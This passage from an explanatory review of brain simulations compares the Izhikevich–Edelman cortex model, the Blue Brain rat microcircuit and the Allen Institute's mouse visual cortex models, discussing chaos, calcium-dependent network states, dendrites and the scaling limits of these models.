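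The activity therefore depends on anatomy and on connections the network learned from noise, without any sensory experience. Measured anatomy alone was also not enough to produce plausible activity in *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2015), which simulated 32 visual areas with 4.13 million point neurons. At first, either the excitatory cells of layers 5 and 6 were almost silent or the network fired far too fast. Schmidt and colleagues used mathematical theory to find corrections within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, which changed the number of inputs by 11.3 per cent on average. They also supplied random external input throughout.

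### One extra spike

Without noise, two runs from the same starting state are identical, so any difference between them must come from what the experimenter changed. Izhikevich and Edelman added one spike to one pyramidal neuron in layer 2/3 of the frontal cortex in one run. The total electrical activity looked much the same in both runs for a few hundred milliseconds, then diverged completely as extra and missing spikes spread until they had changed the activity of every neuron.

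Removing a spike had the same effect. The type and location of the neuron made no significant difference, and on average the activity took 400 milliseconds to diverge by one standard deviation. Larger networks diverged faster. Adding a single excitatory input instead of a spike could also make the activity diverge, but this took longer and often didn't happen. Sensitivity to such small changes is a defining feature of chaos.

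Izhikevich and Edelman offer two interpretations. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only the statistics of firing are meaningful, or every spike may matter because it helps determine what the brain does next. In support of the second, they cite experiments in which people could detect the stimulation of a single touch fibre and rats responded to the stimulation of single cortical neurons. But reliable detection requires a similar response each time, whereas in a chaotic network each small disturbance leads to different activity. If a random spike changes later activity as much as a meaningful one does, sensitivity to single spikes alone cannot show that they carry information.

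Ramezanian-Panahi and colleagues list the extreme sensitivity among the model's shortcomings. Other models seem to share it, though this model's unusually strong synapses may exaggerate it. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) added one spike to a noise-free version of the Blue Brain Project's simulated piece of rat cortex, and its activity also diverged from that of the unaltered run. With realistic noise, the difference in voltage between two runs from the same state grew to more than half its eventual size within 20 milliseconds. Yet when weak input arrived from the thalamus, many of the same cells briefly fired at reliable times, to within a millisecond. Spike timing may therefore be meaningful only while a stimulus is driving the network. Izhikevich and Edelman could not have seen this in their experiment, because their network had no stimulus.

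Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, found that one extra spike in the primary visual cortex affected all 34 areas of their network in less than 50 milliseconds. This figure is not directly comparable to Izhikevich and Edelman's 400 milliseconds, because Pronold and colleagues recorded when any group's spike count first differed at all, while Izhikevich and Edelman measured how long the overall activity took to become substantially different.

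### Rhythms, waves and slow signals

In the self-sustained state, pyramidal neurons fired irregularly, two or three times per second. Basket cells averaged 7 to 8 spikes per second in most layers and more than 20 in layer 5. Izhikevich and Edelman describe these rates as similar to those recorded in living animals, citing measurements in awake rabbits.

Basket cells often fired every 20 to 25 milliseconds, which produced local gamma rhythms of 40 to 50 cycles per second. Neighbouring regions were out of step, so the rhythms cancelled when averaged over about a centimetre. This matches the observation that gamma is weaker in recordings from the scalp than from electrodes inside the brain.

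Across the whole network, the strongest rhythms were delta, at 1 to 3 cycles per second, and alpha, at about 10. Delta is typical of sleep and alpha of an awake but idle cortex, so the mixture does not clearly correspond to either state. In a project description written before the paper and listed on Grantome, a research grant database, the team said they had so far modelled ongoing activity only during sleep. They expected that finding other states would require an extensive search of the parameters.

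In the model, regions corresponding to the motor and somatosensory cortex had a strong beta rhythm of about 20 cycles per second. All areas have the same local circuit, which is unrealistic but serves here as an experimental control, because the regional difference must then come largely from the long-range connections.

Waves of excitation also appeared and disappeared across the surface, spreading up to a centimetre at about 0.1 metres per second. Waves travel at a similar speed in brain slices and in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats, but faster in the motor cortex of monkeys.

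To find the slowest patterns, which took minutes to measure, Izhikevich and Edelman converted the model's activity into a simulated fMRI signal and kept the fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second. They then correlated the signal at every location with the signal in a region matching the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the midline. Some regions' signals rose and fell with that region's signal, while others moved in the opposite direction. The maps look like those from people at rest, which also show opposing networks, but Izhikevich and Edelman do not give a numerical measure of the match.

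Pronold and colleagues did measure how well their model's activity matched human fMRI and single-neuron recordings, while varying the strength of connections between areas. Most measures agreed well when these connections were 2.5 times as strong as in the original version, but even then the model did not fully reproduce the human correlations, a shortfall that a resemblance between two maps might not reveal.

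### What the smaller scale changes

Izhikevich and Edelman greatly reduced the density of neurons and synapses to make the computation manageable. Pronold and colleagues put the human cortex at 16 billion neurons. The 2008 model's cortex is a quarter as wide, so it has a sixteenth of the surface and would hold about a billion neurons at human density. The model has a million neurons, including those in the thalamus, so its density is roughly a thousandth of the human figure. Each model neuron also has about a twentieth of a real neuron's synapses.

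In *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes of realistic cortical models*, Joglekar, Chariker and colleagues (2019) took a full-density model of monkey visual cortex and gradually removed up to 98 per cent of the cells. Without other changes, the results were catastrophic. Modest adjustments to the synapses restored average firing rates and the cells' preference for lines at particular angles in versions 10 to 20 times smaller than the real cortex. Other aspects of the activity remained abnormal. Realistic firing rates, one of the main matches Izhikevich and Edelman report, are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the activity is realistic.

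The 2008 model's waves and slow correlations are more vulnerable to this problem. *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections unifies spontaneous, visually and optogenetically driven V1 dynamics* reports that reducing the density of neurons distorts both travelling waves and correlations. In its V1 model, the distortion levelled off once the density was within a factor of five of that in real cortex, and the 2008 model is far outside that range.

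The 2008 model is also hard to test, because no animal has its combination of human tracts, cat circuits and rat neurons. No set of recordings can test the whole model, so each result has to be compared with whichever species offers suitable data. Pronold and colleagues also object that the model gives every area the same average number of inputs per neuron and simplifies which layers the long-range connections link. Their own model improves on its density, with realistic numbers of neurons and synapses within each patch of cortex. But it uses point neurons, which have no dendritic structure, and replaces the thalamus with random input, so it lacks two of the features most central to theories of consciousness.

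The largest gap is the lack of sensory input. Izhikevich and Edelman said they were still calibrating the model, and that this work included comparing its responses to various inputs with those of a real cortex. In their published experiments, they also never removed the thalamus or cut its connections, so the results do not show whether the loops through it helped to sustain the activity or whether the cortex could have done so alone. In a lecture abstract titled *Large scale model of the human brain*, Izhikevich (2009) promised results on simulated lesions, strokes and tumours, which could begin to distinguish between those possibilities.

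## How was the Blue Brain cortical microcircuit built, and what did it reproduce?

Izhikevich and Edelman spread a million simplified neurons over an entire cortex. The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Lausanne in 2005, instead put about 31,000 detailed neurons into a third of a cubic millimetre of simulated rat cortex, as densely as in real tissue. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram, Muller and colleagues report that this network reproduced several recordings from living animals without being adjusted to fit them. But the match held only in a narrow range of conditions, and the researchers did not fit the layer 5 cells to produce the calcium spikes that dendritic integration theory requires.

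### From stained cells to a filled volume

The data came mostly from the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch on the hind limb in two-week-old rats. Markram's team recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team digitally traced 1,009 of those. The classification had 55 types.

Slicing cuts off branches, so a program regrew them. For dendrites, it drew concentric shells around the point where the dendrite begins and counted what the neuron's intact branches did in each one. A branch can continue, fork or end, and the program gave each event the probability

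$$P(E\mid O,S)=\frac{N_{E,O,S}}{N_{O,S}}$$

Here $O$ is the branch order, which increases by one at each fork, and $S$ is the shell. $N_{O,S}$ is the number of intact branches of that order in that shell, and $N_{E,O,S}$ is the number of those in which event $E$ happened. If 20 such branches reach a shell and 5 fork there, a cut branch of the same order has a one in four chance of forking there. This method assumes that a neuron's dendrites look statistically alike in all directions, which isn't true of axons, so the program repaired axons with intact pieces from other cells of the same type. It then made varied copies of each neuron by randomly changing the lengths and angles of its branches.

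The hind-limb area has no natural columns that could set the width of the model, so the team widened a cylinder until the dendrites at its centre stopped getting denser, at a radius of 210 micrometres. The cortex was 2,082 micrometres thick on average, which gave the cylinder a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres. Earlier counts of neurons disagreed by a factor of two and were all too low to account for the number of synapses, so the team made a new count and found about 108,700 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, the cylinder holds about 31,500 neurons, of which 87 per cent are excitatory. A program scattered the neurons within their layers and gave each one a shape whose branches would end in the right layers.

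### Channels, contacts and synapses

To find out how the cells fire, the team injected currents into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 patterns. Ten of these occur in inhibitory cells, and inhibitory cells of the same shape can fire in different patterns. Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 morpho-electrical types.

The team then placed up to 13 kinds of ion channel along the branches of a model cell and used the same general method as Hay and colleagues to search for channel densities that reproduced its firing. They applied these densities to other cells of the same shape type, tested those cells with new stimuli and kept the roughly 40 per cent that responded within the experimental range. This left 121,231 different model neurons.

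Connections began as places where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to touch it. The program found about 638 million of them. If each touch were a synapse, nearly every pair of neighbouring cells would be connected, which is not the case in real cortex. The program therefore pruned the touches in three stages:

1. It removed a fraction of all touches at random.
2. It removed connections with too few touches, because real connections usually have several synapses.
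3. It removed more connections at random, until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the chance that two cells connect both matched measurements.

About 37 million synapses remained, or one touch in 17. They form 8 million connections, with an average of 4.5 synapses each.

Synaptic strength was harder to determine, because nobody had measured it for most of the 1,941 pairings of cell types. For pairings with published values, the simulated responses were consistently too weak. Markram and colleagues concluded that the published values were too low, since an electrode at the cell body cannot fully control the voltage in distant dendrites. They raised excitatory strengths about threefold and inhibitory ones about twofold, then used averages for the pairings without data. In ten pairings that they had not used for this correction, simulated and recorded responses had a correlation of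 0.6, a moderate match that allows large errors in individual pairings.

| Part of the model | What the team measured or took from experiments | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cell shapes | 1,009 traced neurons | Branches lost in slicing, and the varied copies |
| Cell numbers | Layer thickness, density, share of inhibitory cells | The share of each type, from the cells that happened to stain well |
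| Electrical behaviour | Responses of more than 3,900 neurons | The density of each channel in every model cell |
| Wiring | Density of synaptic swellings on axons, and details of a few pairings | Which cells connect, and where |
| Synapses | Strength and short-term behaviour in a few pairings | Strength and behaviour in all the others |

Several independent checks supported the model. The team estimated from the free space on the dendrites that the volume should hold 184 million synapses in total, and electron microscopy of real tissue gave 182 million. Other researchers had found with electron microscopy that connected neurons share more synapses than expected from chance contact, and the same analysis of the model gave a comparable result.

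Only a fifth of the 184 million synapses come from neurons inside the simulated volume. The rest come from fibres that originate elsewhere in the brain, and nearly all of these are missing from the simulation. To compensate for the missing input, most runs used a steady current into each cell body to bring the neurons closer to their firing threshold.

### Calcium and the state of the network

The main result concerns calcium in the fluid around the cells, not calcium spikes inside dendrites. When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium flows in from this fluid and makes transmitter release more likely. Slice experiments usually use 2 millimolar calcium. Measurements in living brains give 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal passes from waking into sleep.

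Markram and colleagues joined seven microcircuits into a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons and changed the synapses' release probabilities to imitate different calcium levels. At 2 millimolar, the whole network fired in bursts about once a second. In the single microcircuit, such bursts began in layer 5, spread down to layer 6 and then up through layers 4 to 2. At 1 millimolar, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and independently. The team then lowered the calcium level in real slices on an electrode array, and irregular firing again replaced the slow bursts.

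The likely cause is that excitatory and inhibitory synapses differ in their sensitivity to calcium. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory responses towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. Above a certain calcium level, inhibition cannot stop excitation from spreading. The effect was clear when the team stimulated fibres from the thalamus. At 2 millimolar, four fibres were enough to set off a large, uniform response across the whole circuit, whereas at 1.25 millimolar the response grew with the number of fibres and stayed near where they ended.

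The team built separate versions from the measurements of five rats, and the switch occurred at a slightly different calcium level in each, between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar. Silencing particular layers or cell types also moved the network towards one state or the other, so calcium is one of several possible controls.

Theorists already knew from much simpler models that the balance of excitation and inhibition determines whether a network fires synchronously. The reconstruction added an estimate of how much calcium changes that balance, and a prediction the team could test in tissue. The reconstruction did not reproduce the alternation between active and silent periods that neurons show in deep sleep. Markram and colleagues suggest that this may require the thalamus, other cortical areas or neuromodulators. Later Blue Brain work on acetylcholine began to address the role of neuromodulators.

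### Comparisons with living animals

The team next compared one version of the circuit with four published findings, leaving its parameters alone, a policy they called "zero tweak".

In the first comparison, the researchers imitated the deflection of a single whisker by sending one spike down each of 60 thalamic fibres. As in recordings from anaesthetised adult rats, most model cells responded within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells usually fired first. But fewer cells reduced their firing after the stimulus in the model than in the rats.

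The second finding matched a theoretical proposal about why neighbouring cortical neurons fire so independently although they share much of their input. In the model, as in the proposal, excitatory inputs to different cells rose and fell together, but inhibitory inputs rose at nearly the same time and cancelled the excitation. A neuron tended to fire when this cancellation failed, in gaps of less than 10 milliseconds.

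The other two findings concern patterns across many cells. In living rats, groups of three layer 5 neurons repeatedly fire in a particular order with precise delays after activity begins, and groups in the model did the same. Some real neurons ("choristers") follow the average activity of their neighbours, while others ("soloists") fire independently of it. The model had both kinds, but its share of choristers was somewhat too high.

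These results are impressive for a circuit built from slice data, but the claim "without parameter tuning" needs a qualification. The team ran all the comparisons at about 1.25 millimolar calcium, close to the switch between synchronous and asynchronous firing. When they lowered calcium to 1 millimolar, in the middle of the range they give for living brains, the precise three-cell sequences vanished. They predict from the model that the findings from living animals appear only near the switch. That may be true of real cortex, but it also means that the model matched those findings only when calcium was in a narrow range, slightly above the waking range.

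The team also tested how well the circuit could tell stimuli apart. Many layer 5 pyramidal neurons responded differently to inputs 150 micrometres apart, and a few to inputs 50 micrometres apart. The timing of the first spike carried more of this information than the number of spikes. When the team built circuits of different sizes, the calcium level at which the switch occurred stopped changing with size at around 300 minicolumns (narrow vertical groups of about 100 neurons), roughly the size of the original circuit. Markram and colleagues take this as evidence that such a circuit is the smallest unit that can process information in the cortex. But this result mainly concerns the pattern of spontaneous activity in an isolated network, and a perceptual task could well need a much larger network.

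### Can the layer 5 cells produce calcium spikes?

The 2015 model gives little reason to think so. Its builders saw no significant bursting in excitatory cells from two-week-old rats, so they fitted all the model's excitatory cells to a single firing pattern, a continuous train of spikes that gradually slows. They used responses to steps of current and measurements of how far spikes travel back into the dendrites, but did not fit the cells to the calcium spike, which is the other half of BAC firing.

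A model can show a property it wasn't fitted to reproduce, but Hay and colleagues found that fitting steady firing alone does not reliably produce BAC firing. Age also matters, because the rats in which Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann discovered BAC firing were at least two weeks older than those used for the Blue Brain model.

Without a calcium spike, input to the tuft has little influence on these cells. Signals in the model's apical dendrites fell to about 37 per cent of their size over every 174 micrometres, compared with every 273 micrometres in adult rats. If the loss continued at these rates for 700 micrometres, 2 per cent of the signal would reach the cell body in the model and 8 per cent in adult rats. The team attribute the difference to the thinner dendrites of young animals, and model cells with thicker dendrites came close to the adult figure.

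Even cells capable of BAC firing would have had little opportunity to produce it in this network, because the simulation lacks the long-range fibres that supply most of the tuft's input. A steady current helps to replace these fibres, but it enters at the cell body, so it cannot provide the tuft with context.

### Adding a thalamus

The thalamic input in the 2015 model came through one fibre per minicolumn, with endings based on data from the ventral posteromedial nucleus, which carries whisker signals to the cortex. Together these fibres made about 2 million synapses, 1 per cent of the estimated total. The experimenters decided when the fibres fired, and the cortex could not influence them, so the model had no thalamocortical loop.

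In 2023 a Blue Brain team led by Elisabetta Iavarone published a separate, detailed model of the mouse thalamus and reticular nucleus, with about 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses. It reproduced sleep spindles, the brief rhythmic bursts of brain activity during light sleep that come from interactions between the two structures. The model received cortical input only through external fibres, so it had no loop through the cortex either.

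*Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (Borges, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) describes how an independent group rebuilt the 2015 cortical circuit and connected it to a simulated thalamus. They rebuilt it in NetPyNE, a more accessible tool for describing networks, partly because the original needed a supercomputer and custom software, some of which was not public. They then added six populations of thalamic neurons, with connections within the thalamus and in both directions between thalamus and cortex. The thalamic cells could fire steadily or in bursts, as real ones do, and the combined model produced synchronous activity across both structures.

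The rebuilt cortex also tests the original method. Borges and colleagues connected cells at random, using probabilities calculated from the original model for each pair of cell types and distance, instead of looking for touches between branches. They also used only five example cells for each of the 207 types. Their network still burst about once a second when they included short-term changes in synaptic strength, and it switched to asynchronous firing when they lowered calcium. So that result does not depend on exactly where each axon touches each dendrite. It could still depend on errors in the cells and synapses, which both versions share. Both also share the layer 5 neurons, and in the one that Borges and colleagues checked, back-propagating spikes were identical to the original's.

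The Blue Brain team extended their model to a much larger stretch of somatosensory cortex. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger model's structure. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers its physiology and the experiments the team ran on it.

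### The promise of a human brain

Markram had promised far more than a piece of rat cortex. In a TED talk in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. Later that year he publicly attacked IBM's claim to have simulated a cortex on the scale of a cat's. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Blue Brain remained a separate, mainly Swiss project, though European money helped pay for the 2015 reconstruction.

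In July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission protesting the Human Brain Project, whose leaders had just removed a group of cognitive neuroscientists from its core plans. The signatories objected that the project had become too narrow and that its management was not transparent, and they threatened a boycott unless the Commission reviewed it independently. The project's leaders replied that cognitive research could continue in partner projects. In 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics, and the project dissolved the small executive committee that Markram had led. The project then put more emphasis on shared research tools.

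Critics also objected to the Blue Brain approach on scientific grounds, because the circuit performs no task and its builders began with data instead of a hypothesis about what the cortex does. The critics argued that if nobody knows which details matter, including as many as possible will not show which ones do.

Markram and colleagues answer part of this. They say that simpler models have been unable to explain why the cortex contains so many kinds of cell and synapse. They also argue that nobody can measure every connection, and that combining sparse data can fill gaps and expose mistakes. Their best example is the low neuron counts, where the model conflicted with the published figures and a new count supported the model. They add that if their wiring rules fail in another brain area or species, the failure will show how its wiring differs. These are good reasons to build such a model,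 but they concern whether the measurements fit together and do not answer the complaint about function. The experiment on telling stimuli apart only touches on that complaint.

The model omits glial cells and neuromodulators, as such models usually do, and its builders say it also lacks lasting synaptic plasticity and direct electrical junctions between neurons. Nobody yet knows which of these a faithful model needs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a central unresolved question. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. To check that, researchers would ideally have the wiring and activity of the same individual, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe such data as exceptionally rare. The Blue Brain circuit combines cells from many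 rats, so nobody can compare it neuron by neuron with any one rat.

Matching the number of neurons in human cortex would take about half a million circuits of this size, with human cell types that researchers had barely begun to sample. Computing time is another obstacle. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, cite a detailed model of rat somatosensory cortex that needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, more than 800 times as long as the activity itself.

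The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online collection of brain atlases, data and simulation software. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over developing its tools and models. *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues, 2015) describes the website that made much of the 2015 work public from the start. Borges and colleagues took the cells for their version from that website.

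## What do the Allen Institute's models of mouse cortex show?

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, modelled the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. V1's function is easier to specify than that of the Blue Brain circuit, which critics said performed no task. *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data* (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes the V1 model. It responds to films, so researchers can compare its activity with recordings from awake mice that watched the same films.

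Billeh and colleagues built the network twice, once with branching neurons and once with point neurons, and the two versions had similar firing rates. The dendrites in the branching version are passive, so neither version can produce the calcium spikes that dendritic integration theory depends on. The similar firing rates therefore don't show that a simulated cortex can do without dendrites.

### One network, two kinds of neuron

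Both versions represent a cylinder of cortex with a radius of 845 micrometres. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations*, which reuses the point-neuron version, gives its size as 230,924 neurons. Layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 each have one excitatory and three inhibitory cell classes, and layer 1 has one inhibitory class, for a total of 17 classes. The inhibitory classes are named after genes that the cells express. Pvalb cells include the basket cells, Sst cells include the Martinotti cells, and Htr3a cells include the neurogliaform cells.

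According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and targets. In the detailed version, only a core with a radius of 400 micrometres contains branching neurons, about 52,000 in all. Point neurons fill the ring around it, because cells at the edge of a network would lack neighbours and behave abnormally.

The neurons in the point version follow the equations

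$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=-g_L(V-E_L)+\sum_j I_j+I_{syn},\qquad \frac{dI_j}{dt}=-k_jI_j$$

The leak term is the same as in the compartmental equation, and $I_{syn}$ is the total current from the synapses. When $V$ crosses a threshold, the program records a spike, resets the voltage and adds a fixed amount to each current $I_j$, which then fades at a rate $k_j$. With these after-spike currents, a point neuron's firing can slow during a long stimulus, as it does in many real cells.

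### From a film to the cortex

Visual input comes from a stand-in for the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamic relay between eye and cortex. *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, which presents the software behind the model, describes 17,400 filters spread over the visual field. They represent 14 types of thalamic cell, with parameters from recordings in the real nucleus. Each filter turns the film into a firing rate, roughly as follows:

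$$r(t)=\max\Big(0,\;r_0+\sum_{x,y,\tau}K(x,y,\tau)\,s(x,y,t-\tau)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the brightness of the film, relative to grey, at position $(x,y)$ and a time $\tau$ before $t$. $K$ is the filter's weight for that position and delay, and $r_0$ is the cell's baseline firing rate. The program then draws random spikes at the rate $r(t)$ and sends them to the model cortex.

Some of the filters respond briefly and others for longer, and Billeh and colleagues used this difference to make cortical cells sensitive to direction. Suppose a cell receives input from slow filters on its left and fast filters on its right. An edge moving rightwards reaches the slow filters first, so both signals peak in the cortex at about the same time and add up. An edge moving leftwards produces two separate, weaker peaks. They chose which filters contact which cell, and this gave every cortical neuron a preferred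 direction before the network ran.

The thalamus in this model is a set of filters that send input to the cortex but receive none from it. The model has no reticular nucleus or higher-order thalamus. A source of random spikes represents the rest of the brain, so the neurons also receive no meaningful feedback from other cortical areas. The model is therefore suitable for studying the first stage of a visual response, but it can't be used to study what happens when activity travels around a thalamocortical loop.

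### Setting and tuning the connections

Billeh and colleagues collected published measurements of how often cells of each class connect. In the model, the probability that two neurons connect depends on their classes and decreases with the distance between them. Excitatory cells are also more likely to connect if they prefer edges at similar angles. Experimenters had found this "like-to-like" pattern in layer 2/3, and Billeh and colleagues extended it to the other layers.

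They then adjusted the strengths of the synapses without changing the pattern of connections. Their targets included the firing rates of real neurons during a grey screen and during a drifting grating, a pattern of parallel stripes that moves across the view. They also required the network to avoid seizure-like activity. Unlike the Blue Brain team's "zero tweak" policy, this approach treats measured strengths as too uncertain to use unchanged, but it also means that a match in firing rates is partly a result of the fitting.

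The tuning suggested a further rule. Vertical stripes can move left or right, so two cells may prefer the same angle but opposite directions. If such cells excite each other strongly, each one also responds to motion in its non-preferred direction, and the network loses direction selectivity. Billeh and colleagues therefore made strength depend on direction:

$$w=w_0\,e^{-(\Delta\theta/\sigma)^2}$$

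In this formula, $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between the two cells' preferred directions, from 0 to 180 degrees, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the strength falls. If $\sigma$ is 50 degrees, a synapse between cells 25 degrees apart keeps 78 per cent of its full strength, and one between cells 90 degrees apart keeps 4 per cent. Connections between excitatory cells also weaken when the places they respond to are far apart along the direction of motion, so the strongest connections are between cells that a moving edge reaches at the same moment.

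These rules are predictions about real cortex, and later experiments support some of them. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, combined recordings and electron microscopy from one mouse and found that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, within and across layers. This supports extending the like-to-like pattern beyond layer 2/3.

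The evidence on direction is less favourable. Rossi, Harris and Carandini (2020), in *Spatial connectivity matches direction selectivity in visual cortex*, traced the inputs to individual layer 2/3 cells. The excitatory inputs lay along the axis of the cell's preferred orientation, much as the model's rule about position would suggest. But a cell's direction selectivity was unrelated to that of its inputs, and depended on how far its excitatory inputs were displaced from its inhibitory ones. The like-to-like rule for direction may therefore make the model behave correctly for a reason that doesn't apply in mice.

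### Testing the model against awake mice

The recordings for comparison came from Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, which can pick up spikes from many cells across all the layers at once. Besides firing rates, Billeh and colleagues compared two measures of how selective the cells are. In their usual form these are

$$\mathrm{DSI}=\frac{R_{pref}-R_{opp}}{R_{pref}+R_{opp}},\qquad \mathrm{OSI}=\left|\frac{\sum_\theta R(\theta)\,e^{2i\theta}}{\sum_\theta R(\theta)}\right|$$

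$R(\theta)$ is the cell's response to a grating moving in direction $\theta$, $R_{pref}$ is its response to the preferred direction, and $R_{opp}$ is its response to the opposite direction. The direction selectivity index (DSI) is 0 if the cell responds equally to both directions and 1 if it does not respond to the opposite one. The orientation selectivity index (OSI) does not distinguish between opposite directions, because of the 2 in the exponent.

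If a cell fires 8 spikes per second for rightward motion, 4 for leftward and 2 each for upward and downward, its DSI is $(8-4)/(8+4)$, or 0.33, and its OSI is $(8+4-2-2)/16$, or 0.5.

Both versions of the model reproduced the general spread of firing rates and selectivity in the recordings, more closely for some cell classes than for others. The comparison was limited because a probe outside the cells records the shape of a cell's spikes but not the genes it expresses. Pvalb cells are easy to identify by their unusually narrow spikes, but Sst and Htr3a cells are much harder to identify, so there was less experimental data to compare with their activity in the model.

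The three measures also differ as evidence. Firing rates were a target of the tuning, preferred orientations came from the arrangement of the filters, and direction selectivity helped to choose the rule for synaptic strength. A network could match mouse cortex on all three and still work by a different mechanism. The results do show that a recurrent network of this size can amplify thalamic input without losing its selectivity or becoming unstable, and that it does so more easily under some wiring rules than others.

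The group's earlier model simulated only layer 4, with 45,000 neurons. Its agreement with experiments also depended critically on the rules for which neurons connect, given what they respond to. When the researchers drastically simplified the model, it still performed satisfactorily on many tests, but matched the experimental numbers less closely.

### What the two versions say about dendrites

Billeh and colleagues report that the detailed and point versions performed similarly on firing rates for the questions they studied. The point version is the better tool for those questions because it needs far less computing. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* used it to study what happens when the visual scene suddenly begins to move. Some excitatory cells in layer 2/3 became more active and others less, depending on the balance between visual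 input and inhibition from within the network. Neuroscientists often explain such opposing responses as a comparison between visual input and predictions from higher areas. This network had no higher areas and no dendrites, so the pattern alone does not prove that a neuron is combining data with context.

The agreement between the versions provides little evidence about active dendrites, because the detailed version has none. Its neurons come from the Allen Cell Types Database, a public collection of recordings and traced shapes, where they are labelled "perisomatic", meaning that all their voltage-dependent channels are at the cell body. Each dendritic compartment has only a leak, its synapses and a link to its neighbours, so the sum over ion channels in the compartmental equation is empty.

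These cells have no voltage-dependent calcium channels in their dendrites, so they cannot produce calcium spikes or BAC firing. They cannot produce NMDA spikes either, because the model's excitatory synapses are of a fast type whose conductance doesn't depend on voltage.

Billeh and colleagues therefore compared point neurons with neurons that had passive dendritic trees. A modeller can often hide the effect of that difference on average firing rates by adjusting synaptic strengths, which had to differ between the two versions anyway because the same synapse affects each kind of cell differently. The tests also left little role for active dendrites, because the model's tufts received no contextual signals. A fairer test would add feedback from a higher visual area to layer 5 cells like those in the Hay model and compare them with point neurons in the same network.

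### Signals outside the cells

Dendrites, even passive ones, do matter for the local field potential, the slowly varying voltage that an electrode measures in the fluid between cells. When an excitatory synapse opens, positive charge flows into the dendrite at that point (a sink) and leaves the cell somewhere else (a source). Because the sink and source are separated, they create a voltage outside the cell. In a point neuron, current enters and leaves at the same place, so the sink and source cancel.

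Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) used the detailed V1 model to study these signals in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations of primary visual cortex*. From voltages $\phi$ at evenly spaced depths, researchers can estimate the current source density, which shows where charge enters and leaves cells:

$$\mathrm{CSD}(z)=-\kappa\,\frac{\phi(z+h)-2\phi(z)+\phi(z-h)}{h^2}$$

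The spacing between recording sites is $h$, and $\kappa$ is the conductivity of the tissue. If the voltage at one depth is 0.1 millivolts lower than at the sites above and below, the result is negative, which indicates a sink.

Rimehaug and colleagues compared simulated and recorded responses to flashes of light and found that they could change the model's firing rates and its pattern of current sinks and sources almost separately. Adjusting the strengths of synapses changed the firing rates but had only a minor effect on the pattern, while moving synapses to other parts of the dendrites did the reverse. Thalamic input and local connections shaped the early part of the pattern, but the researchers had to add feedback from higher visual areas to explain the later part.

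A network can thus have realistic firing rates even when its synapses are in the wrong places, and the error can show up in the field potential. This is a good reason to model dendrites. However, moving synapses may affect firing more in a real mouse than in the model, because real dendrites are active. In Shai and colleagues' simulations of a cell with active dendrites, firing depended strongly on where the inputs arrived.

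### A whole cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a model of the entire mouse cortex. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*. The model has 9 million neurons in 86 regions and 26 billion synapses, an average of about 2,900 per neuron. The neurons' electrical properties came from the same database of cell types as those in the V1 model, and the connections between regions came from the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which maps where axons from each part of the mouse brain go.

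The team used separate software to build the network and to run it. The Allen Institute's toolkit and an extension called bionetlite assembled the cells and connections and wrote them to files. A program called Neulite then calculated the network's activity. Neulite is small and depends on little other software, so the same program can run on a supercomputer or on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

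Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each a computer with its own processor and memory. If the model were spread evenly, each node would hold about 57 neurons and 164,000 synapses. Dividing the model by neuron is convenient because separate cells interact only through spikes, which the nodes exchange as messages. The compartments of one cell affect each other at every time step, so they belong on the same node. Within a node, vector instructions apply the same operation to several numbers at once, which suits a calculation that repeats the same equations for every compartment. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammalian brain are now memory and the connections between processors, with raw processing power less of a problem.

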